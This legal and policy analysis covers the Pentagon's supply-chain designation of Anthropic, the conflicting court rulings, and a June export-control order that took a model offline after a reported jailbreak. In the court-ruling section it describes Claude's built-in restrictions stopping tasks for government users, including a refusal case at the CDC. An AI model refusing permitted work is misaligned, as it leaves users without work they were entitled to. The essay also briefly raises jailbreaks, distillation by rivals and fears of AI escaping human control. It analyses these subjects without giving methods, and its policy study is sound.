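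The government replied that Anthropic's hostility made later sabotage more likely. Its main example was an executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. But the record did not show what the concern was or that anyone had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This left only its distrust of the company, and Lin thought that if distrust were enough, the statute would hardly limit the secretary. The concession also matters for equal treatment, because it leaves no technical basis for treating Anthropic differently from the other vendors Hegseth had said he could turn to.

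The day after the judgment, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin left the Pentagon free to do, but it doesn't make the supplier a saboteur. The objection is stronger for subcontractors, because the Pentagon doesn't choose them directly. The government made the argument about subcontractors to Lin, but Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and the ordinary rules on excluding contractors already cover many subcontracts.

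Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the explanation of alternatives that section 3252 requires. An obvious alternative was to accept Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

The Pentagon's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Amodei. He explained that his office had taken over the task after reorganisations in 2025, but he did not claim that anyone had changed the regulation. The government called all of these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because she could not rule out that Hegseth would have decided differently with better information. Michael was also poorly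 placed to judge whether Anthropic's refusal to concede threatened national security, because he had spent three months trying and failing to get that concession.

Hegseth's post banning commercial dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case to decide. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban, and argued that Hegseth therefore could not have meant what he wrote. Lin treated the post as a final order. Many contractors had responded to it by reassessing their use of Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm.

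### A memo written after the decision

Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. Michael's four-page memo is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a vendor's background report on Anthropic from 26 February, two days after the ultimatum. Lin noted that no agency had documented a supply chain concern about the company in the preceding years.

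In *Biden v. Texas*, the Supreme Court allowed an official to hold a view before the staff work was complete, but the agency in that case then spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already examined once. Lin did not think the Pentagon had time to do the same over a weekend and a Monday.

The reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he had dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was telling the court that real-time access had not been the department's "true concern".

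While officials were calling Anthropic a threat, they were also considering working with it. On 4 March, the day the designation arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The email could be innocent, since an official can distrust a supplier on its present terms and welcome it on better ones. But the government had told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If officials believed that, a signed contract would not have made the company safe. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext and that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. She added that she would have reached the same conclusions without the email.

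Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Some of the evidence came from Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer did not answer yes or no.

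The government won a few points. Lin ruled that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked the authority to order agencies to stop using its products. Four bodies that had taken no part in the measures, including the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim. Five others won only on a claim about unauthorised sanctions, because the record did not show that they had taken a final decision. One of the five, the Commerce Department, lost on free speech and due process because it had removed Anthropic's products from its systems in March, three months before it sent the export control letter.

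### The appeals court in Washington

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit in March to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case ran. Three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused on 8 April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they accepted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", and they expedited the case for that reason.

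With Lin's injunction also in force, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported.

When the same judges heard argument on 19 May, Katsas and Rao doubted that a court should second-guess Hegseth. The government did not persuade Henderson, who said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

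On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the statute covered. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over the military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. The First Amendment claim failed because the Pentagon had acted on the company's refusal of an essential contract term, not on its support for AI regulation. Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic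 met the definition of a supply chain risk.

The two courts differed partly because the statutes differ. Section 4713 does not mention an adversary, and an openly built-in refusal is easier to describe as a way to "manipulate" a product's function than as an enemy's attempt to "subvert" it. The 2018 act also expressly allows the Pentagon to act first and give notice later.

But the judges also interpreted the same events differently. Lin examined one case in which a model refused tasks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She thought Amodei had settled the question about the military operation before the designation, but Katsas considered that question a source of lasting doubt.

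Lin and Katsas also asked different technical questions. Lin asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model that the Pentagon was already running, which it can't. Katsas asked whether a model might already be trained to refuse some requests when it was delivered, and that is possible. A commander who needs a system that will not refuse a lawful order could legitimately object to that, but the objection applies to how AI companies generally train their models, and the Pentagon designated only Anthropic.

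The two rulings are hardest to reconcile on the Pentagon's motive. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term. Lin took the government filing that described a danger no contract could remove as a concession that accepting the term would not have prevented the exclusion.

*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what might count as a supply chain risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, but its complaint is reasonable because many suppliers sell software with limits on its use.

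On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and they had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to grant the request, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are modest evidence without a count of the rehearing requests the court denied.

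The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. That court put the appeal on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin has since replaced the provisional injunction with a final judgment, which the government would have to overturn to revive the section 3252 designation. The government can keep Claude out of the Pentagon without doing so, because the section 4713 designation still stands.

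### What carries over to an order stopping a model

The Pentagon was choosing what to buy. Even Judge Lin thought it could drop Anthropic for almost any lawful reason, and much of the D.C. Circuit's deference in April concerned how the military equips itself during a conflict. An order that makes a model unavailable to everyone interferes with purchases by customers who have no objection to the supplier. The government can't defend such an order as its own choice as a customer, and the company stands to lose far more than its federal business.

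The government had a stronger case for urgency in June than in March. In June officials could cite a reported jailbreak of a publicly used model, whereas in March the Pentagon let Anthropic keep supplying the technology it had called a threat for up to six months. Lin's due process ruling therefore does not decide what officials owe a company when they have a plausible reason to act quickly. Her findings about control do not apply to Fable 5 either, because Anthropic controls access to that model but had no access to the models on the Pentagon's systems.

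Her rulings under the APA may be of little use to a company that receives an is-informed letter, because ECRA exempts most export control decisions from the APA's judicial review provisions. That exemption is less of an obstacle to constitutional claims, and her reasoning about mistakes applies to them directly. The Pentagon acted on a false belief about how Claude works, which Anthropic's engineers could have corrected in an afternoon. A short written exchange might also have narrowed the June dispute over the jailbreak, even in the hours before the order or the first days after it.

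The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's chance to respond could come after the exclusion had taken effect. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, 91 days later. A supplier that keeps its other customers can survive a wait that long. A review of the June order that took the same time would have ended more than two months after Anthropic's users had their models back.

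## The case for letting the executive act first

Supporters of quick executive action think officials who reasonably fear serious harm should be able to switch a model off immediately and hear the company afterwards. A supplier can wait three months for an answer about a contract, but they worry that an attacker could need only an afternoon when the government's hearing takes three days. Some supporters are concerned about China and others about AI that nobody can control, so they would not always use the power in the same cases.

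### A capability that nobody can recall

David Sacks, the most prominent defender of the June order on national security grounds, presented it as a last resort. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Hegseth went further and celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Neither man set out a general theory of emergency powers, but the argument behind their position is easy to reconstruct.

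The argument for acting first is that a company can switch a hosted model back on, but no government can retrieve a capability from a foreign intelligence service that has learned to reproduce it. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) writes, "You can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated." Hoefer, a government relations strategist, doesn't take a side, but he thinks critics dismiss this argument too easily. If officials wait for proof that a model gives an adversary something new, the adversary may use it before they have that proof.

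How far this justifies a shutdown depends on what is leaking. If spies have already stolen a model's weights, cutting off its customers does nothing about the stolen copy. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, takes many queries. Every hour of access improves the copy, so a quick order can still keep part of the capability from being copied. With a jailbreak, an order stops attackers from producing new code, but they keep what they have already produced. Hoefer mentions distillation as one of the worries behind the unconfirmed report that a China-linked group had access to Mythos. If that report was right, it was a better reason to act within hours than the flaw Amazon found.

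The evidence may also be secret. Officials might know about a danger from an intercepted message, and they could lose the source by explaining how they know. Even unclassified evidence can be risky to circulate, because attackers could reuse a working jailbreak. These are good reasons to keep evidence from the public, but weaker reasons to keep it from the developer, whose engineers have to fix the flaw. In June, Anthropic was even able to show Amazon's report to an outside expert.

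Judges are also poorly placed to decide within hours how dangerous a model is. They would have to compare its abilities with those of other models and guess what a capable attacker could do with the difference. Hoefer doubts that the agencies can do this well either, since it requires up-to-date knowledge of what models around the world can do. But even if the agencies do it poorly, they can do it better than a court, because the Commerce Department has a testing body with access to the models, while a judge has only two sets of sworn statements.

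Finally, fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. In June, officials were using "Mythos level" as their line, and before the month was over they had put an OpenAI model in the same class. If Congress had written that line into a statute, the statute might soon have covered every serious product on the market, and it might also have missed a model that was dangerous in some way nobody had thought to measure. Discretion allows officials to move the line as models improve, and they can still publish where it currently is.

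### Putting the burden on the developer

The precautionary argument applies even without a foreign adversary. The campaign group ControlAI worries about AI systems escaping human control, a danger that is the same whether or not the user is American. An export control would therefore be the wrong tool, even if it happened to shut the model down.

Supporters of making developers prove their models safe argue that a developer knows far more about its model than anyone else and earns money for as long as the model is running. On this view, a developer whose model stays online during a dispute has a reason to prolong it, while taking the model offline gives the developer a reason to produce its information quickly. They also argue that, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak, finding one serious flaw is some evidence of others. Governments already require drug manufacturers to show that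 a new medicine is safe before selling it.

A developer probably could not meet this burden without a definition of "safe". If "safe" meant having guardrails that nobody could bypass, as officials reportedly demanded in June, a temporary order would become a permanent ban. A narrower burden would be workable. The developer would have to show that it had fixed a particular flaw, or that the flaw gave attackers little they didn't already have.

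Amodei shares some of the precautionary view but would require somebody to find the danger before the government acts. Rozenshtein reports that the blocking power Amodei called for in June would cover models found "in light of third-party assessment" to present unacceptable risks, and that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism. A strict precautionary rule would let the government act simply because nobody had found the model safe.

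### What a delay costs and what a mistake costs

Both groups are making a claim about expected costs, which is easier to assess with numbers. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a hearing takes three days. Officials think there is a one in a thousand chance that someone will use a flaw in that time to cause $50 billion of damage, and that a shutdown would prevent it. Waiting for the hearing has an expected cost of $50 million. Keeping the model offline costs its developer and users $10 million a day. If officials act first and hold the hearing during the shutdown, the shutdown starts three days earlier, which costs $30 million. Acting first has the lower expected cost, even though the attack will almost certainly not happen.

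Now suppose that half of such alarms are false and that officials take 18 days to reverse a false one. A false alarm then costs $180 million. A genuine one still costs only $30 million, for three extra days offline, because the model would have gone offline after the hearing anyway. Acting first therefore costs an average of $105 million per alarm, and waiting is cheaper. With these numbers, acting first is worthwhile only if officials reverse false alarms within seven days.

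| Situation | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials reverse a false alarm in 3 days | $50m | $30m | Acting first |
| Officials reverse a false alarm in 18 days | $50m | $105m | Waiting |
| 3 days, but a false alarm also drives away $200m of business for good | $50m | $130m | Waiting |
| 3 days, but attackers could do four-fifths of the damage with other models | $10m | $30m | Waiting |
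| 3 days, but the chance of an attack is one in 10,000 | $5m | $30m | Waiting |
| 18 days, but the attack would cause $1 trillion of damage | $1,000m | $105m | Acting first |

The ability to restore a hosted model supports acting first, but only if someone is obliged to restore it promptly. Supporters of fast action should want a quick hearing after the order, because it makes the order easier to justify.

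Frequent orders change the calculation mainly because officials who issue them are probably acting on weaker tips. Twenty orders a year, each based on evidence as good as in the first row, would save twenty times as much as one. But a single order based on a one-in-10,000 tip loses $25 million, more than the $20 million gained from a good one. The daily cost would also change, because twenty three-day shutdowns would take a model offline for 60 days a year, and few hospitals or banks would keep relying on it.

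The last row shows why people who fear catastrophe are not very persuaded by any of this. If the possible damage is $1 trillion, acting first is cheaper even with an 18-day correction, unless the chance of an attack is below about one in 9,500. Nobody can currently estimate the risk from a jailbreak that precisely. The calculation therefore favours acting first for anyone who takes a catastrophe seriously, but it also makes the decision depend almost entirely on a probability that officials have to guess.

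The pandemic provides better evidence of the harm delay can do. Sen Pei and two colleagues estimated that starting control measures one week earlier would have avoided 54% of reported US deaths from Covid-19 up to 3 May 2020. Pozen and Scheppele (2020) cite this estimate in *Executive Underreach, in Pandemics and Otherwise*, while discussing leaders who do much too little about a real threat. But hearings and lawsuits did not cause President Trump's delay in early 2020, and giving a reluctant official more freedom to act would not have made him act sooner. The precautionary view therefore seems to need a duty to intervene as well as a power to do so.

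### The theory that courts will defer anyway

Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, defend strong executive power on different grounds. They think the law can do little to restrain the executive in an emergency, and that it is a mistake to design institutions as if it could. In *The Executive Unbound: After the Madisonian Republic*, Posner and Vermeule (2011) argue that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world because Congress and the courts react late and know less than the executive. Posner (2020) restates the argument in *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, writing that a frightened public and their own ignorance leave Congress and the courts little choice but to "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best". In this view, politics restrains a president, through elections, public opinion and the opposing party.

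Vermeule had applied the idea to agencies in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009). The title refers to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi supporter who argued that no legal code can specify emergencies in advance. Vermeule describes two kinds of gap in American law. In a "black hole", the law exempts the executive from review. In a "grey hole", a standard such as "reasonableness" formally applies, but judges apply it so gently that only the façade of legality remains, as Evan Criddle summarises the idea in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*. Vermeule thinks trying to eliminate these gaps is utopian.

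According to Vermeule, judges defer because they believe the executive has better information than they do, and they believe this more strongly in an emergency. He concedes that vigorous review is logically possible but calls it "institutionally impossible", in a passage quoted by Epstein (2023) in *Administrative Law Consequentialism*.

The AI cases of 2026 offer him some support. ECRA's exemption from the APA is close to a textbook black hole, and the D.C. Circuit cited an ongoing military conflict when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. But Judge Lin blocked the parallel designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is hard to reconcile with the word "impossible".

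The June order fits the political half of the theory fairly well, because it ended without a court ruling after members of Congress and security executives objected. Rozenshtein points out that the government also had its own reason to settle, since a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. But Anthropic is a famous company with powerful customers, and a start-up with 30 employees would struggle to get 80 executives to sign a letter for it. If the government issues an order in a non-public letter, the public may also not know to object.

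In *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Huq (2012) objects more generally that law and politics restrain presidents together. His best example is the 2008 financial crisis, where the theory ought to work perfectly because the problem was urgent and technical, and few legislators understood it. Yet Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, for legislation, because the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority. Posner and Vermeule answer correctly that Congress eventually passed most of what the executive wanted, but a president who could ignore the law would not have needed to ask Congress.

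### The pandemic as a test

Covid-19 struck almost every country at once, so scholars could study many governments' responses to the same emergency. In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed the responses of more than a hundred governments in the first months of the pandemic. For each country they recorded the legal basis for the response, whether courts or the legislature had overseen it, and whether regional or local governments had pushed back.

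*The Pandemic and Constitutionalism* (Halmai 2022) reports that at least one of these checks was present in 82% of the 106 countries in the final sample. Only six democracies had none. *Emergency Powers During the Pandemic* (Arnhart 2020) reports from the same survey that just 43% of the countries whose constitutions provide for a state of emergency had declared one, and that the ten or so governments that acted without any clear legal basis were all authoritarian. Some of the checks did constrain the executive. When Israel's prime minister ordered the use of mobile phone data to track infected people, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed legislation.

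Still, "at least one check" is a low standard. Halmai points out that oversight by a body that isn't independent restrains no one, and *Expectations and Vietnam’s responses during COVID-19* objects that the local governments in the survey are executives too. A mayor who defies a president to impose a stricter lockdown limits the president's power but not the government's. The six democracies without a check included Australia and Switzerland, which suggests that the measure does not track abuse closely.

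American court decisions are a more direct test of Vermeule's prediction. LeClercq's *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* (2022) collected 51 lower-court rulings under the APA on federal pandemic measures and found that judges ruled against the agency in nearly 63% of them. Studies of the early 2000s had found a rate of about 15%. Epstein examined rulings on whether the government could withhold classified documents and found that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had no significant effect on deference. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the result would be the same if judges had already deferred heavily before 2001.

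Posner and Vermeule have a good reply to most of this, and Ginsburg and Versteeg supply part of it. Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that theories of the unbound executive came from national security crises and fit those better than pandemics. A pandemic moves slowly, the relevant information is scattered around the country, and the central government needs local officials to carry out its policies. In Harvard Law Review's *States of Emergencies*, written in April 2020, they also accepted that courts widely defer in emergencies, "at least until the crisis is over". LeClercq's rulings are consistent with that, since the earliest dates from September 2020, six months after President Trump declared a national emergency. An order that lasts 18 days would end long before courts stopped deferring.

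A dangerous model resembles a security crisis in its speed, because a hacker can act within hours. But Vermeule's theory also depends on the government being better informed. The government may know more about foreign spies, but the developer knows more about the model, its safeguards and what its users have been asking for. The developer also has to carry out the order. This weakens the case for deferring to officials who have not yet spoken to the company, and it suggests that even a one-hour call can be worth the delay.

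The pandemic also gives some reason to doubt that executives use emergency powers only when they need them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that political economy, roughly the incentives of the people in power, largely explained how governments used emergency provisions in the first wave. Many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Posner himself had become less confident by March 2020. He still expected the courts to act "slowly and at the margin, if at all", but wondered whether a country that could elect Donald Trump could tolerate a powerful presidency with weak institutional checks.

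All fifty American governors used sweeping emergency powers, and many state legislatures eventually responded by stripping governors of powers that had developed over generations. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, describes this response and considers it a shortsighted overcorrection. If he is right, the political check came too late to help anyone affected by a bad order and left the next governor with less power to respond to an emergency.

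## The case for holding the government to existing law

On this view, an official who wants to stop a model has to find a statute that covers it and follow that statute's procedure. If no statute covers it, the model stays online. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months after the seizure, the Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

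Supporters argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal authority in June, and that whoever inherits a power to stop models will eventually use it for politics. Only the second argument is a reason to oppose new legislation as well. People can accept the first and still want a new law. Rozenshtein, for example, thinks Congress will have to write a proper framework if the government means to keep switching models on and off.

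### Weights, answers or access

Export controls cover goods, software and technology, so the department has to identify which of these leaves Anthropic when somebody uses Fable 5. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the cleanest fit. In January 2025, under President Biden, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its control list through a published rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026. A control on weights would also have affected only Anthropic's own foreign staff, possibly including people it needed to fix the flaw, because customers never receive a hosted model's weights.

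The government has a better case for treating the models' answers as the controlled technology, because the answers plainly reach the user. ECRA's definition of technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item" (GovInfo, 2019). Working attack code might be necessary for a hacking tool that the department already controls. But Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary. The theory also justifies blocking only attack code, whereas Lutnick's order stopped a Canadian from getting help with a spreadsheet. Rozenshtein explains that to justify a ban on all foreign users, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about the strength of those safeguards.

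The remaining candidate is access to the running model, which is what Lutnick actually restricted.

### What counts as a release

Under ECRA, as reproduced on the customs law website CustomsMobile, an export "includes" sending an item out of the United States and, separately, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The word "includes" helps the government because it suggests that other things might count too, but BIS gave up most of that advantage by writing "means" in its own regulations.

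For foreigners inside the country, the dispute is over the meaning of "release". Under the regulations, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges either with them in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary conversation with Fable meets neither condition, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it reveals no technology.

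The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Giving a foreign engineer in California a complete working copy of a program is therefore generally not a deemed export, and a Fable user gets much less than that.

This argument is strong for foreigners in the United States, but it doesn't help a customer in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so for users abroad it matters whether anything controlled crosses the border.

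### Three opinions on cloud services

BIS had answered that question for cloud companies, which asked it for advice on three occasions.

- In October 2008, a company asked about renting out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) replied the following January that the service was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.
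- In 2011, BIS advised that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign IT administrators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) described.
- In September 2014, a company asked about foreigners who use an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS replied that November, in BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), that "there is no export of software".

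All three were still on the BIS website in June, and Mayer Brown reports that the industry had relied on them widely. The advice about nationality matters most because a company that trusted it had no export-control reason to build a nationality check. Without that check, a ban on foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone.

But the opinions do not settle the matter. Each was a reply to one company about its particular facts, and the official who signed the 2009 letter warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company in that case could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer supplies the program itself. The 2014 opinion is closer to an AI developer's situation, but it also contains the sentence most useful to the government: "there may be export of technology in this context".

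Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called the 2014 approach literalist, since a foreigner who uses Photoshop remotely can do everything he could do with a copy on his own computer. The criticism is fair if export controls are meant to limit what foreigners can do. BIS was free to change its position, but agencies normally acknowledge such a change and explain it to the people who relied on the old position, and Lutnick's letter went to one company. ECRA's exemption from APA review makes the duty to acknowledge and explain a change harder to enforce.

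The government could also rely on a provision about software keys, which BIS added in December 2024. A key that lets someone use a program needs the same licence as the program, and officials might compare an account login to such a key. But almost every cloud customer has a login, so this reading would leave very little of the 2014 opinion in effect. In November, the law firm Wiley still described remote use of software as outside the historical definition of an export, provided that the user receives no code, licence key or controlled technology (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

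### The risk that rivals copy the model

The government will probably argue, according to a Harvard Law Review essay, that access amounts to a release because rivals can copy a model by distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the regulations still exclude object code.

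That is a good reply about how to read the regulations, but it doesn't reduce the danger. If distillation is cheap enough for rivals to do at scale, officials have reason to want a rule about it. But distillation takes many queries, so the danger supports limits on bulk use, or a ban on suspected laboratories, much better than it supports cutting off someone who asks one question.

The regulations also exempt software and technology that a company has published, including through subscriptions open to anyone. If using Fable counts as receiving it, as the government's theory holds, then every subscriber had received it, and Anthropic could argue that it had published the model. The government would answer that subscribers weren't free to pass the model on, as publication requires. That is true, but the reason is that they never had the model. This argument doesn't help Anthropic with Mythos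 5, which went only to selected partners.

### A rule about military intelligence

Even if access is an export, Lutnick needed a ground for requiring a licence. The power he cited comes from BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* and covers "specific exports" that might reach the military intelligence bodies of listed countries. These countries include Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little reason to expect a licence for a user in Canada.

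The government's best answer is that the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese officer could use a friend's account in Toronto, and Anthropic had no way of checking. That would justify controls on some users in friendly countries, especially if the company couldn't identify its users. But it is hard to see how every use by every foreigner counts as "specific exports", or why the controls should cover a French engineer at Anthropic whose identity the company already knows.

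Officials also had a narrower option. Since 2021, BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* has required licences for some activities by Americans that support military intelligence in certain countries, including China, even where no controlled item is involved. The rule can cover a service that is not an export. The department could have used it to act on a real suspicion about a Chinese user, but not against Canadians in general.

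### What Congress has been asked to add

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the *Remote Access Security Act*, according to The Lobby's page on the bill. The bill would give the department power over foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Congress Docket's entry on the bill shows that it went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in June. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

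The House and Senate are considering quite different bills. The House version would cover any foreign person if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, which comes close to authorising what Lutnick did. The Senate's own *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) would not authorise it. It covers only governments, companies and people tied to certain adversary countries, and only items on the published control list. It also applies to rented computing infrastructure, which does not include finished chatbots, and the power would end after ten years.

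Critics of the order treat these bills as evidence that the department did not already have the power, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, says ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". Two House members still called remote access to chips a loophole on 26 June, two weeks after the order, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). This evidence is useful but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

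In November, the department wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, and it did so by controlling the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The department published the rule, opened it to comments for 60 days and gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. Officials may have controlled the chips simply because chips cross borders, but the rule shows that they could deal with remote access without calling it an export.

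The legal argument against the June order is strong overall. The department's case is weakest for foreigners living in the United States and users in friendly countries, and strongest for dangerous answers sent to users in China or Russia. An order limited to those answers might well have survived a legal challenge. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later.

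### The choke point

The other argument would apply even if the June order had been legal. Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made it in May, when the White House was only considering a review of new models. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that a company needing approval before it can earn any revenue will agree to almost anything, so the approval requirement "will inevitably become a tool of political power". One administration might ask for guardrails against cyber weapons, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

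Loesel gives China as an example. In 2022 its government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public AI services. Regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology, which turned registration into licensing. The example shows how this change can happen, but it is weak evidence about how often it would happen in the United States, because China is a one-party state without independent courts.

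Some scholars of executive power share the worry for different reasons. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes an administration that organises government around control of key points in the economy "in order to reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules". The idea builds on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Loesel sees companies mainly as victims, but this essay predicts that the largest ones will welcome the arrangement because being a "trusted partner" of the government protects them from smaller competitors.

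Unclear conditions increase the government's leverage, because nobody can prove that an official added a political requirement if the requirements are unknown. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June arrangements a de facto licensing regime and argues that the administration itself does not seem to know what would satisfy it.

If an emergency power lasts long enough, misuse is likely, though not inevitable, even if few officials would abuse it. If one administration in four would misuse the power, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so over five presidential terms is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. But by the same calculation, if each term has a one in four chance of producing a model that only a government order could stop, there is also a 76% chance of needing the power. The case for holding the government to existing law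 therefore depends on misuse being worse than an emergency nobody can stop, which is plausible if the emergency is an ordinary jailbreak and much less plausible if it is a catastrophe.

The American evidence is mixed. Anthropic did promise the government computing power and earlier access to its models while trying to regain its own access to them, which looks like Loesel's first step. But these promises concerned security, and no one has reported that officials asked for changes to the models' political views. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its speech, and the Pentagon had used an existing statute to do so. If existing powers can already be abused, refusing to create another does not solve the problem. Supporters can reply that Lin stopped that abuse by enforcing the statute's limits.

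### Alternatives to a stop power

Loesel's alternative is voluntary testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have given their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2024, and many other leading companies agreed in May 2026 to do the same. Without any new law, developers could share a model with significant new abilities a few weeks early, which would give officials time to warn the people who need to fix their systems.

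Testing finds some problems while they are still easy to fix, but the June case shows its limits. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5, yet a jailbreak surfaced two days after launch. A tester also has no power over a company that ignores the results. Just Security's essay gives a reason to doubt that voluntary testing avoids the choke point, since companies may join because they fear the consequences of refusing or expect favours.

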